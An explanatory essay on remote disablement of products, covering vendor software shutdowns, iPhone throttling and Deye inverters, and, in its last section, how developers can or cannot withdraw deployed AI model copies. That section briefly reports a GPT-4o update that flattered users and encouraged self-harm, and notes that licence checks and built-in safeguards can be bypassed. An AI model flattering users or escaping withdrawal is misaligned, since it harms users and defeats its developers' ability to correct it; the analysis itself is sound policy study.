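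The maker should also decide which functions will need the server. This is easier at the design stage than later, when the engineers have moved to other work. The maker can test its decisions by disconnecting the internet in a house full of its own products and seeing what stops working. A heater should still heat, a lock should still open, and the maker should be able to explain why anything else doesn't work.

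A plan for closing the service is of little use if the company has no money left to carry it out. The maker with 10,000 hubs would need $400,000 for a last year of service, not counting refunds. It could set that money aside while it is still selling hubs, and protect it from creditors if the law allows. It could also write the unlocking update then and keep it current. It should check early which parts of the software it licensed from other companies, because it can't publish those without their permission.

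## Judging whether a remote disablement is legitimate

Revolv's owners had paid for their hubs in full. A maker seems to have a better claim to switch off something the customer has refused to pay for, and software vendors were doing this more than twenty years before Revolv sold its first hub. Lawyers call it electronic self-help, which is the use of electronic means to enforce a contract without going to court first.

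### Logisticon's midnight call to Revlon

In 1989 the cosmetics company Revlon hired Logisticon, a small Silicon Valley firm, to write inventory software for warehouses in Phoenix and in Edison, New Jersey. According to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990), Revlon complained that the software never worked properly. On 9 October 1990 it said it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold payment until Logisticon fixed the bugs. Early on 16 October, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software. In a fax a few hours later, Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, called this "the only leverage available" and offered to restore the systems within hours of an agreement on payment.

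Logisticon restored Revlon's systems on 19 October, under some pressure, according to Gallagher. Revlon said that by then two distribution centres had been idle for three days and it had sent hundreds of workers home. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the disputed bill at $180,000 and reported Revlon's claim that as much as $60 million in goods had not shipped. *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993) gives $20 million in delayed deliveries. Revlon presumably shipped most of those goods later, so neither figure measures its losses, but even the lower one is more than 100 times the bill.

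Gallagher said a small company had no other remedy left. Logisticon's annual sales were under $20 million and Revlon's were $3 billion, so a long lawsuit might have ruined Logisticon even if it was in the right. But the pressure on Revlon came from its idle warehouses and would have been just as great if the software had been worthless. Revlon sued, accusing Logisticon of "extortionate acts", and the companies settled on undisclosed terms, so no judge decided who was right.

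Logisticon called the shutdown a repossession, and American law lets some creditors take goods back without asking a judge. A lender can tow a car when the borrower stops paying, as long as it does not "breach the peace", which rules out violence and breaking through a locked door. If the goods were hard to move, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and loans that US states have adopted, also allowed the lender to "render equipment unusable" on the debtor's premises. Logisticon could have used these rules only if its contract leased the software to the customer or gave Logisticon a claim on the software as security for the debt.

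Gitter pointed out that the ban on breaching the peace does little to restrain a software vendor, because it exists to prevent fights and a vendor working over a phone line never meets the customer. A debtor also could not normally recover damages for business lost because of a repossession, and such losses matter much more when a warehouse system is disabled than when a car is taken. Gitter concluded that the law should bar self-help in most software disputes.

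The few court decisions from those years depended largely on whether the vendor had been open about the switch. In 1991 a federal court in Minnesota sided with a company that had deactivated software leased to two farm-equipment dealers, because the dealers had stopped paying and the contract allowed cancellation. A federal court in Oklahoma had earlier issued an injunction against a vendor that used a disabling device without telling its customer. A Missouri appeals case about a programmer who used a lock to enforce a contract ended in punitive damages.

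### The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act

The body that drafts model laws for US states tried to settle the matter with the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. Virginia and Maryland adopted it in 2000. No other state followed, and the drafters withdrew their support on 31 July 2003, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Developments of Note* (2003). Several states passed "bomb shelter" laws to stop vendors from applying it to their residents. The act is still useful because it sets out in detail when a company may switch off a customer's software.

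*Limitations on electronic self-help*, in the Code of Virginia, bans the practice in mass-market transactions, which include nearly everything a consumer buys. A business customer can agree to it, but only by accepting that term separately from the rest of the licence. Before a shutdown, the vendor must give 45 days' notice, describe the breach it alleges and name a contact. Even then, it may not go ahead if it has reason to know that the shutdown will seriously harm public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest in a way that affects people outside the dispute. The customer can ask a court for an injunction, and the court must consider the request promptly.

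If Logisticon had given 45 days' notice on 16 October instead of shutting the software down, it could not have acted before 30 November. The court in San Jose had scheduled a hearing for 15 November, so a judge would have heard both sides while the warehouses were still running. UCITA's original text required only 15 days' notice, which would have allowed Logisticon to act on 31 October, two weeks before the hearing.

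That short period was one of several problems raised in *Protecting Your Corporate Client Against the Pitfalls of UCITA* (McDonald, 2000), written by a lawyer at the Principal Financial Group for other companies' lawyers. E-mailed notice would count even if the recipient was on holiday and never opened it. UCITA did not clearly stop a vendor from going ahead with a shutdown after the customer had corrected the breach. The threat of a shutdown alone could make a customer pay money it did not owe, and code for disabling software would also be a security hole that a former employee might use. McDonald advised customers to insist on a court order before any shutdown. If the vendor objected that it couldn't afford to sue, the customer could promise to pay the vendor's legal fees if the vendor won. That would have met most of Gallagher's complaint.

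A companion rule in the Code of Virginia, *Electronic regulation of performance*, treats expiry far more leniently than a shutdown command. A vendor may build in a limit that stops the software when the contract's stated term ends, without giving notice. It may not use such a limit to punish a breach of contract, but refusing to reverse a limit's effect does not count as self-help. So a vendor that wants to cut off a customer on a one-month licence can apparently let the month run out, while a vendor that sends a shutdown command on the same day must first give 45 days' notice, even though the customer's warehouse stops in both cases. Anyone judging a lease should therefore consider what happens to the person who depends on it, including how long they have to find a substitute. The companion rule sensibly gives vendors no permission to lock customers out of their own data.

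### Ownership, and what a licence can add to it

A maker that disables something a customer already has can claim authority from a licence the customer accepted, its own property rights, safety law or a court order. Most makers of consumer devices first argue that they sold the hardware but kept ownership of the code, and that the customer agreed to terms allowing changes.

Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz attacked this reasoning in *The End of Ownership* (2016). Under a rule lawyers call exhaustion, the copyright holder loses control over a copy of a printed book once it is sold, so the buyer can lend it, resell it or keep it. A software licence lets the seller avoid this rule by saying that the customer bought only permission to use the code. That mattered less when software came in a box, but a lock or a thermostat now does very little without its code, so a company that controls the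 code also controls the object, even though the shop still says "buy" and charges a purchase price.

On this view, copyright is a good reason for a maker to stop people from copying its software, but not to stop a thermostat from working. Perzanowski wrote on perzanow.ski that the Revolv closure was "an egregious abuse of the power" that connected devices give their makers. Openly temporary deals are still acceptable under this argument. A customer who rents a video recorder for $10 a month has no grounds to object when the rental company takes it back, provided the company called it a rental. The argument is weakest for dangerous products, because owning a car has never included a right to drive it with failing brakes.

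A licence term that nobody reads is weak evidence of consent, and someone who buys the device secondhand may never have seen the terms. Even a clear term can fail the unfairness test that FTC staff considered in the Revolv case.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof is more concerned with physical injury in *The Internet of Torts* (2019). Some car lenders install a starter interrupt, a device that lets them stop the engine from starting, and use it within days of a missed payment. Crootof cites reports of parents who couldn't take a child to the emergency room and of lenders disabling cars that were idling in an intersection. Customers have trouble suing because their contracts limit the company's liability and mention the switch, which makes it hard to treat its use as a wrong. Crootof proposes an implied warranty that any remote interference will be reasonable, and would treat careless interference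 as a kind of product defect.

Crootof concedes that remote control makes lenders more willing to finance risky borrowers and reduces confrontations in which somebody might get hurt. Still, an owner might find a remote shutdown more intrusive than a tow truck, which in many states can't enter private property. Crootof cites another law professor, Julie Cohen, who imagined a repossession team that could beam a disputed item out of a living room. Few people would deny that this was an intrusion, even though nobody had broken a door.

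A borrower who signs a loan agreement can accept the inconvenience of a disabled car, but can't accept danger on behalf of other people, such as a child in the back seat. A contract is therefore a poor justification for any shutdown that puts others at risk.

### When the danger is to somebody else

Danger to bystanders is the main reason for letting a maker override an owner. The person in the next flat did not agree to live beside an overheating phone and can't return it. Warnings leave the decision with the owner, who bears only part of the risk and may think it tiny. The maker often knows more about the defect than anybody else, and sometimes only the maker can reach every device the same day.

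Safety law gives makers a reason to act but not always clear permission to override the owner. In the EU, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately take the necessary corrective measures, warn consumers and inform the authorities. American companies have a similar duty to report hazards to the CPSC. Neither duty specifies what the maker may do to a device whose owner refuses the remedy. Even when a maker acts for safety, it may therefore need to rely on its licence terms for permission.

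A court order is better authority for disabling a device than the maker's own opinion, but the court may never hear from the people affected, such as the subscribers whose recorders were at stake in TiVo's case against EchoStar.

Anyone making the bystander argument must also count the danger that a shutdown creates. Suppose 10,000 faulty heaters are in use, and the maker expects five of them to start fires this winter. Capping them all at half power would prevent four of those fires. Shutting them all down would prevent the fifth as well, but 10,000 households would need other heating. If two of those households started fires with old paraffin heaters, the shutdown would cause two fires and prevent only one more than the cap. The maker can't know these numbers precisely, but it can consider how people would heat their homes after a shutdown.

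Makers also have financial reasons to call something a hazard, since disabling an old product may be cheaper than repairing it and some owners will buy a new one. Someone other than the maker should therefore be able to check the evidence, even if the check comes a few days after an emergency shutdown.

### Apple's slowing of iPhones with worn batteries

A worn lithium-ion battery has trouble delivering a sudden burst of power. When the processor draws one, the voltage can drop so far that the phone shuts off, even with plenty of charge left. In January 2017 Apple released iOS 10.2.1, an iPhone software update that prevented many of these shutdowns by limiting the processor's peak speed on phones with weak batteries. The limit applied to several models from the iPhone 6 to the first iPhone SE, and Apple later extended it to the iPhone 7. Owners noticed that their phones were slower, but Apple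 had not told them why.

In December 2017 John Poole, founder of the company behind the speed test Geekbench, published results from many iPhones that showed clusters of unusually slow phones after the updates. Apple confirmed the limit two days later. It apologised before the end of the month and cut the price of an out-of-warranty battery replacement from $79 to $29. In March 2018, iOS 11.3 let owners see their battery's condition and turn the limit off.

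The limit itself is easy to defend, because a slow phone is generally more useful than one that dies in the middle of a call, and some owners would have chosen the limit. But an owner who didn't know the cause might reasonably have decided the phone was getting old and spent several hundred dollars on another, when a $79 battery would have restored its speed. Apple stood to gain from that mistake, whether or not it was intended. Apple could easily have told owners about the limit, which would have worked just as well.

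In October 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million and Samsung €5 million for unfair commercial practices. It found that Apple had pressed iPhone 6 owners to install iOS 10, which was developed for the iPhone 7, without warning them that the new system needed more power. Apple then issued the update that reduced the shutdowns, again without warning owners that it might slow their phones. Half of Apple's fine was for not telling customers enough about how batteries age and how to look after them.

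The authority fined Samsung after finding that it had pressed owners of the Galaxy Note 4, a 2014 phone, to install a version of Android prepared for the Note 7. Samsung had not warned them that the extra strain on the hardware could cause serious malfunctions, and it then charged a high price for repairs outside the warranty. The fine was unrelated to the battery cap on the Note 7. Unlike Apple, Samsung had not set out to slow the phones, but an update that degrades a device by accident still leaves the owner worse off and needing help.

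In 2020 the French consumer-protection authority also fined Apple €25 million, and Apple agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a class action in the United States, while denying wrongdoing. The Italian and French penalties were for failing to inform customers, so they don't settle whether a maker may impose such a limit on owners who know about it and object.

### Who disabled the Deye inverters?

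A solar inverter turns the direct current from panels or batteries into the alternating current that a house uses. Around 15 November 2024, some Deye inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message that the device was not allowed there. Deye is a Chinese manufacturer that also builds inverters for Sol-Ark, an American company that has reportedly held exclusive US rights since 2018. Other dealers had been selling Deye's own brand in the country anyway.

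Early reports blamed Sol-Ark for the shutdown. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* later added a correction saying that no Sol-Ark inverters were affected and that Sol-Ark probably couldn't disable Deye's. Sol-Ark told heise online that it had no control over Deye's actions, according to *Photovoltaics*. Deye denied controlling the inverters remotely. It said it had built in a function that regularly and automatically checked whether each device was authorised, and that only "a few inverters" had shown the warning.

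Deye is therefore most likely responsible for the shutdowns, even by its own account. It designed the check and presumably decides which devices pass. Whether an employee disabled the inverters in November or had written a rule beforehand makes little difference to a family without electricity. Deye's statement does not explain why inverters that had been working began to fail the check at about the same time, which would be useful to know.

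Deye cited safety, saying that its contracts forbid distributors from selling products in the United States without UL certification, an American safety approval, and that uncertified equipment could be dangerous. But it named no defect in these inverters. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, said the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which are a commercial matter. BornCity also mentions reports of disabled inverters in Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama.

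A reader in Costa Rica commented under the BornCity article that a European-version inverter had left the house without power or running water for 16 days, until Deye supplied a code. The comment is unverified, but if it is accurate it counts heavily against the safety explanation, since entering a code doesn't make unsafe wiring safe. On the present evidence, Deye appears to have disabled the inverters mostly to protect sales territories. The owners had no part in the dispute, and Deye could have pursued the dealers instead.

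In May 2025 Utility Dive relayed a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said somebody had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere "from China" the previous November. They probably meant this episode, although Utility Dive did not name Deye. A message about permitted countries fits a sales dispute better than an attack. Worry about an attack is still reasonable, because a government or thief who controlled the same check could switch off inverters in many homes at once.

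Deye had a much better case in Germany. It had sold some small inverters for balcony solar panels without a safety relay, a switch that disconnects the device from the grid, so they did not meet the German standard. Deye offered an external relay box and sent out updates that required it. Some owners blocked the update server, but according to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, a later update arrived from other internet addresses and their systems stopped feeding in power. Deye overrode people who had deliberately refused, but it could point to a specific missing part, the relay was free, and installing it restored power, though sometimes not until the following day.

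### Can there be a duty to disable?

People injured by a dangerous product will want to know why its maker left it running if it could have shut it off. American law has traditionally required less than a shutdown. Many courts hold that a seller who discovers a serious danger after the sale must warn buyers if it can reach them. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law also includes a duty to warn, but it makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if a regulator ordered the recall under a statute, or if the seller voluntarily undertook one and handled it carelessly.

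The EU's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives makers a stronger financial reason to act. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. It treats a maker as in control of a product for as long as the maker can supply software updates, itself or through another company.

Suppose a heater is safe when it goes on sale in 2027. In 2029 the maker learns that a newly found software flaw can make the thermostat stick, but does nothing, and a fire spreads to the flat next door. The neighbour can claim compensation without having bought the heater. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed for safety and the maker could have supplied them. If the maker had sent an update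 and the owner had refused to install it, the maker would probably keep the defence.

The rule would have made less difference in the Note 7 case. The batteries were defective when Samsung sold them, so a manufacturer in Samsung's position is liable for the fires whether or not it can update the phone. Updates would still let it reduce the number of fires it has to pay for.

None of this creates a duty to disable a product. According to its preamble, the directive does not itself oblige anyone to provide updates. The text also leaves unclear whether an update that shuts a product down "maintains" its safety, and no court has yet decided. Makers still have a financial incentive to shut products down early, because the directive makes them pay for deaths, injuries, damage to other property and the destruction of personal data, but not for the loss of the defective product itself. An owner whose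 heater the maker has disabled must seek a refund under sales law, consumer law or the contract. However, a shutdown that wiped an owner's family photos could lead to a claim under the directive.

Apart from what the law requires, a maker has a moral duty to disable a product only when it seriously endangers other people, the maker can end that danger remotely without creating a comparable one, and warnings and a free remedy have failed to get the product out of use. Samsung's Note 7 nearly met these conditions by late December 2016, because many thousands of the phones were still in use despite the recall.

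A duty to disable dangerous products should fall only on makers that already have the means. If the law punished every maker that couldn't disable its products, companies would build switches into things that don't need them, and intruders could take control of those switches. Courts would also need to accept a well-judged partial limit as meeting the duty, because otherwise a cautious company would disable its products completely at the first report of smoke.

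### Six questions

The following test combines the cases and rules discussed so far, but no court applies it in this form. It can help a manager plan a shutdown or help someone else judge one afterwards.

1. **Who is endangered?** Count the people at risk if the product keeps working, and also those at risk if it stops. Lost revenue and infringed rights matter, but they are not dangers.
2. **Would less do?** The alternatives include a warning, a cap, a free part, or a claim against the dealer who broke the rules. If a maker rejects them all, it should be able to say why.
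3. **Who decides?** A maker with money at stake should get a regulator or court to agree, or at least to check the evidence soon after an emergency.
4. **What notice do owners get?** UCITA's 45 days is a reasonable starting point when nobody is in danger. A fire may justify an hour, but owners should still hear what the maker did and why.
5. **What remedy do they get?** A refund covers the purchase price. Owners may also have lost notes, data, installation costs or days without power.
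6. **Can anyone appeal or reverse it?** Some shutdowns will hit the wrong device. Owners need a person to contact, and the maker needs a tested way to switch a device back on.

| Question | Note 7 (final US update) | Kindle | Revolv | iPhone | Deye inverters (Americas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is endangered? | Owners and bystanders; some owners also lose a phone for emergencies | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody directly, though sudden shutdowns could matter in an emergency | Deye cited safety but named no defect; owners lose power |
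| Would less do? | Samsung tried a 60% charging cap first | Yes, pay the rights holder | Yes, keep the functions that need no server | Yes, tell owners and offer a battery | Yes, pursue the dealers |
| Who decides? | Samsung, after talks with regulators and carriers | Amazon, after a complaint | Nest | Apple | Probably Deye |
| What notice? | Weeks for this update, after months of warnings | None | 75 days, later extended | None that explained the slowing | None reported |
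| What remedy? | Refund or exchange | Refund; later the book or $30 | Full refund, after protests | $29 battery, 11 months later | Discount on a new inverter, from Sol-Ark |
| Appeal or reversal? | No clear route back | Amazon restored books after a lawsuit | FTC inquiry, but the hub stayed dead | Owners could turn it off from March 2018 | One reported unlock code, after 16 days |

The answers shouldn't be added up into a single score. Serious danger to other people can excuse short notice and let a maker act before seeking approval. It does not excuse failing to refund owners, because a refund doesn't delay the shutdown. If nobody is in danger, the maker has time to seek permission first, and should have either the owner's specific consent or an order from a court that has considered the owners' interests.

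Amazon and Deye do worst on this test because both took away something customers had paid for, without warning, to settle a dispute with someone else. Apple's limit would have passed most of the test if Apple had explained it and offered a cheap replacement battery in January 2017. Nest's refund came late but made up for much of the harm.

Samsung has the strongest case of the five, but a Note 7 owner who depended on the phone and could not get to a shop had no obvious way to ask for another week. Samsung could, for instance, have set up a phone line at little cost to grant one short extension and send a replacement by courier.

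## Finding which copies of a local AI model can be reached

Samsung knew roughly how many Note 7 phones it had sold, and all of them could receive its software updates. An AI developer may not know how many copies of its model exist, and may be unable to update them all. Whether a copy can be withdrawn depends on how it got onto the device, so the same model can be easy to withdraw from a phone and impossible to withdraw from a laptop.

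A vendor-managed copy is part of an operating system, browser or app, and the company behind that product maintains it. A licensed copy is stored on a customer's own machine, usually encrypted, and runs only with a program or key from the developer. An open-weight copy is a file that somebody downloaded and runs with freely available software. A stolen copy is one taken without permission.

To disable any of these, the developer needs the same parts the heater company needed. The table shows which of them normally exist.

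| Part of the switch | Vendor-managed | Licensed and encrypted | Open-weight | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of copies | Device and version records | Contracts and licence activations | Download counts only | None |
| Update channel | The product's ordinary updates | A licence server, if the machine is online | None | None |
| Signed command | Yes | Yes, as a renewed licence | Nothing checks for one | Nothing checks for one |
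| Component that obeys | The operating system or app | The program that decrypts the weights | None | None |
| Rollback protection | Often | Only with a clock the customer can't set back | None | None |
| Usual weak point | Owners who don't update | A customer who copies out the decrypted weights | No channel at all | The developer may not know of the theft |

One model can have copies in several of these groups. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models for anyone to download. Chou and Chang (2026) wrote in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that Gemma 4 is the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano, the model Google builds into Android phones. Google could presumably remove Gemini Nano from those phones with an update, but anyone who had downloaded Gemma 4 to a laptop would keep it. An order to disable "the model" therefore has to specify which copies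 it covers.

### Apple's withdrawal of news summaries

In January 2025 Apple withdrew one function of a model it managed on customers' phones. The function, available on its newest iPhones, condensed several notifications into a short summary. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, understood that an Apple model with three billion weights wrote the summaries on the phone itself. In December 2024 BBC readers received a summary with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Another summary turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested".

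These summaries looked as if they came from the news organisations' own apps. *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the BBC complained in December and heard nothing until January, when Apple promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. Critics said a label was not enough. Apple then announced that it would temporarily suspend summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with the test versions of iOS 18.3.

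Apple released iOS 18.3 to the public on 27 January, and owners could install it from the phone's ordinary update menu. According to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025), the update removed the news summaries and put the remaining summaries in italics. The model stayed on the phone and continued to summarise notifications from other apps, so Apple limited only the use that had caused the complaints.

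The change came with the new software, so an owner who stayed on iOS 18.1 or 18.2 would have kept the news summaries. It's hard to tell how many did, because Apple doesn't publish figures for smaller releases such as these, as AppleInsider noted. Just before the new software came out, iOS 18 was on 68 percent of all iPhones and 76 percent of those introduced in the previous four years, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18 Installed on 76% of iPhones* (2025). By June the shares were 82 and 88 percent. These figures count a phone still showing false headlines on 18.2 the same as one with the fix, and a phone on iOS 17 never had the feature. Apple could probably work out from its own records how many phones got the change, as Tesla did for its camera fix.

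The press had reported Apple's plan by 16 January, so most owners had to wait 11 days for the fix. In the meantime, they could turn off the optional summaries themselves. That wait was tolerable for wrong headlines but would be too long if a model told people to mix dangerous chemicals. A vendor that wants to act within hours can have the feature check a small signed settings file every day, so the vendor can switch off one function without waiting for the next system update.

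Apple also switched news summaries back on. In July 2025 a test version of iOS 26 offered them again, but owners had to opt in and saw a red warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning, 9to5Mac reported. Apple later restored the option for all users in the finished version. After a month, 9to5Mac thought the summaries were performing better than before. A vendor can repair an honest mistake more easily when it can still reach the devices.

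### Licensed weights on a customer's machine

Suppose a hospital pays for a model that drafts discharge letters, and runs it on its own server so that patient records never leave the building. The developer delivers the weights encrypted, along with a program that decrypts them and renews a 30-day lease every day. If the developer finds that the model misstates drug doses, it can refuse to renew the lease, and the hospital's copy will stop within 30 days. The developer also knows whom to phone, and a call would probably stop the letters before the lease ran out.

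The weakness of this arrangement is that the server has to keep the weights decrypted while the model runs, because it can't compute with encrypted weights at a useful speed for a large model. An administrator with full control of the machine could copy the decrypted weights and run them with free software that never checks a licence. The developer can make this harder by tying the model to special hardware that keeps the decrypted weights out of the administrator's reach. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, expect such hardware locking to be useful only in niche applications.

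A hospital has little reason to try this, since it wants correct letters, technical support and a good relationship with its supplier, but a customer that bought the model to misuse it has a strong reason. A licence is therefore much better at containing a defect than at stopping a determined abuser, and it takes effect slowly for customers who negotiated long periods offline. The developer has to choose the lease length and the hardware before the first customer gets a copy, because a copy that already runs without a check will not start making one.

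### Two open-weight models that their developers withdrew

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show how an open-weight release differs from a hosted one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, because users would have kept the copies they had.

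In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and the company deleted it a few hours later. According to Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for whether a model produces things like threats, insults and slurs. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again before Microsoft deleted it.

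OctoAI, which rented out access to models on its own servers, was one of the companies that kept WizardLM-2 available. It had a security firm, Vijil, run the kind of test Microsoft had skipped, using 9,900 prompts. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, where higher is better, and the model Microsoft had built it from scored 89.46. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and Microsoft's own test may have been stricter. Still, the score suggests that Microsoft withdrew the model because it had skipped a procedure, not because it knew of a hazard, which helps explain why other people felt free to keep using it.

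Microsoft also had little legal power to get the copies back. The largest re-uploaded version carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the work. The licensor cannot revoke the licence from users who follow its terms. Microsoft might have argued that its researchers had no authority to grant the licence before finishing the checks, but it would have had to argue this with people all over the world.

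The re-uploaded copies kept spreading. Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models, and its page for one copy, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, shows 9,808 downloads in a single month. According to the page for another copy, Hugging Face does not track its downloads. Someone else converted the first copy into a compressed format and published it on Hugging Face as *WizardLM-2-8x22B 8.0bpw h8 EXL2*. A converted file has a different digital fingerprint from the original, so a blocklist of known files would miss it until someone added the new fingerprint.

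Paying customers could use the model for more than two years. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies, reports on its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* that no provider has served the model since 18 November 2026, 31 months after Microsoft withdrew it. Hosts often drop old models as customers move to better ones, and that probably explains the end of service better than anything Microsoft did.

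Google's withdrawal of Gemma was narrower. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. On 31 October Google said it would remove the model from AI Studio, a website where people could try it without installing anything. Google said AI Studio was a tool for developers, but other people had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, according to VentureBeat.

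Blackburn wrote to Google again on 21 November, arguing that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing about developers who had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications (quoted in Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She was right, and nothing Google did to its own website could have affected those copies. But the removal did close the easiest route for people who were likely to believe the model's answers and could not install it themselves.

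Blackburn also told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them. Google could do this with Gemini, which it hosts, but not with the copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded. In that letter, Blackburn put Gemma's downloads at more than 200 million. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that the family had passed one billion by August 2026. The withdrawal from AI Studio therefore did not stop the family from spreading, but the total includes newer versions, so it doesn't show that people kept downloading the one that had defamed the senator.

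Developers can't rely on the safeguards built into open-weight copies, since users can remove them, and this became much easier in 2026, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

### Stolen weights

If a thief copies the weights of a hosted model, the developer immediately loses control over that copy. The thief can run it on a machine the developer doesn't know about, using software with no licence check. The developer might not notice the theft for months and might never learn how many copies exist. If the thief took encrypted weights without the key, the file is useless, so the key needs at least as much protection as the weights.

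Stolen copies are easier to deal with than open-weight ones. There may be only one at first, and a thief who hopes to sell the model or keep an advantage has a reason not to publish it. Police who seize the right server could then eliminate every stolen copy, which nobody could do for Qwen or Gemma. The developer also never licensed anyone to share the weights, so it can demand that websites and hosting companies remove them, on grounds that Microsoft lacked for WizardLM-2. If the thief does publish the file, the developer has the same problem as with an open-weight model and also has to confirm, to its embarrassment, that the file is genuine.

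### Why downloads don't count running copies

*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen family of open models passed three billion downloads in August 2026, and that Alibaba has published more than 460 open models. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to 王 (2026), in *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell*. Gemma 4 had more than 150 million downloads by 9 June, less than ten weeks after its release, according to Eisinger (2026), in *See what 3 builders are making with Gemma 4*.

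People also modify these models and publish the results. 王 reported that Hugging Face hosted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models. Alibaba and Google give higher totals, more than 300,000 for Qwen and more than 100,000 for Gemma, probably because they count other websites too. A developer that wanted to withdraw a flawed model would have to consider every model derived from it, since a flaw can survive modification.

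Download counts don't measure how many copies of a model are running. If a company downloads a model once and installs it on 500 laptops, the counter records one download for 500 copies. A test server that downloads the model for each of 500 automated tests and deletes it afterwards adds 500 downloads but leaves no copies. The count also doesn't go down when somebody deletes a file, and a download to a laptop counts the same as a download to a server with a million customers.

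Some copies are missing from the counts. The Hugging Face figures leave out downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* reports that, according to a Google engineer, the billion does not include the copies built into Android and Chrome. Google can reach those copies most easily, so even a perfect download count would be a poor guide to what a withdrawal could achieve.

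A developer can hide a watermark in a model's weights to identify the model later, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compression or further training. Another method compares two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. Charting all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models in a day. Both methods also require access to the model being checked, or at least to its answers, and researchers have neither for a copy on a private laptop.

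### Working out how many copies remain

The formula for remaining active copies, N(1 − r)(1 − p(1 − b)), works for AI models if r is the share of copies that people have chosen to delete, since people don't return models to the developer. As before, p is the share of remaining copies the command reaches, and b is the share of those whose owners get round it. The figures below are invented, and each row starts with ten million copies.

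| Case | r | p | b | Copies still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed model, after one month | 0% | 80% | 1% | 2,080,000 |
| Managed model, after six months | 0% | 95% | 1% | 595,000 |
| Open-weight model | 0% | 1% | 50% | 9,950,000 |
| Open-weight model, after a warning | 20% | 1% | 50% | 7,960,000 |

The last few hundred thousand copies of the managed model are mostly on phones whose owners rarely update, and the vendor can message those owners.

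For an open-weight model, p would be zero if every copy were a bare file. The table assumes 1 percent because some copies sit inside apps whose makers could issue an update that removes the model. It also assumes that half of the affected users would download the model again elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the command stops 50,000 of ten million copies. A warning that persuades one holder in five to delete the file stops almost two million, about 40 times as many.

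The formula also assumes that N stays the same, which is reasonable for phones but not for files. If the holders of the remaining 9,950,000 copies made one new copy for every hundred they had, they would add 99,500, about twice as many as the command stopped. Since nobody knows N for an open-weight model, a published "success rate" for withdrawing one gives very little information.

### What can still be done about copies nobody can disable

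The developer can take the model off its own pages and ask websites such as Hugging Face to remove re-uploaded copies. This stops people who would have found the model through an ordinary search, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. It works best in the first minutes. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within a few hours, which was already too late. Someone also has to look for renamed and converted versions, and removing the original can attract attention. OctoAI described users clamouring for WizardLM-2 because they presumed it was toxic.

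Hosting companies can matter more than websites when a model is large. The largest WizardLM-2 has 141 billion weights, which take up about 70 gigabytes even at half a byte each. That is too much for most home computers, so many users would rely on a host. A host can stop serving a model to all its customers at once, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

Suppose 10,000 people use a withdrawn model, and the hosts that serve 90% of its hosted users agree to drop it. If the model is large and 9,000 people use it through hosts, 8,100 lose access and 1,900 keep it. If it fits on a laptop and only 1,000 people use it through hosts, 900 lose access and 9,100 keep it. Some of those who lose access will move to a host that refused to drop the model, or rent a server and run it there.

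A search for a model's name may not find every host. OctoAI, for example, served WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to swap in other models later. Featherless, another commercial host, offered the same re-uploaded copy (*WizardLM 2 8x22B*, 2024). A developer asking hosts to drop a model should send them samples of its answers, or a way to test for it, as well as its name.

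Warnings help most when the model is defective and its users are honest. A clinic whose model gets drug doses wrong will want to know, and it will probably delete the file if the developer offers a corrected version, which serves the same purpose as a refund in a product recall. The developer can post the warning on the model's page and write to the people who published modified versions, who can pass it on to their users. A warning will not persuade someone who wants the model because it is dangerous, and that person may learn from it which model to get.

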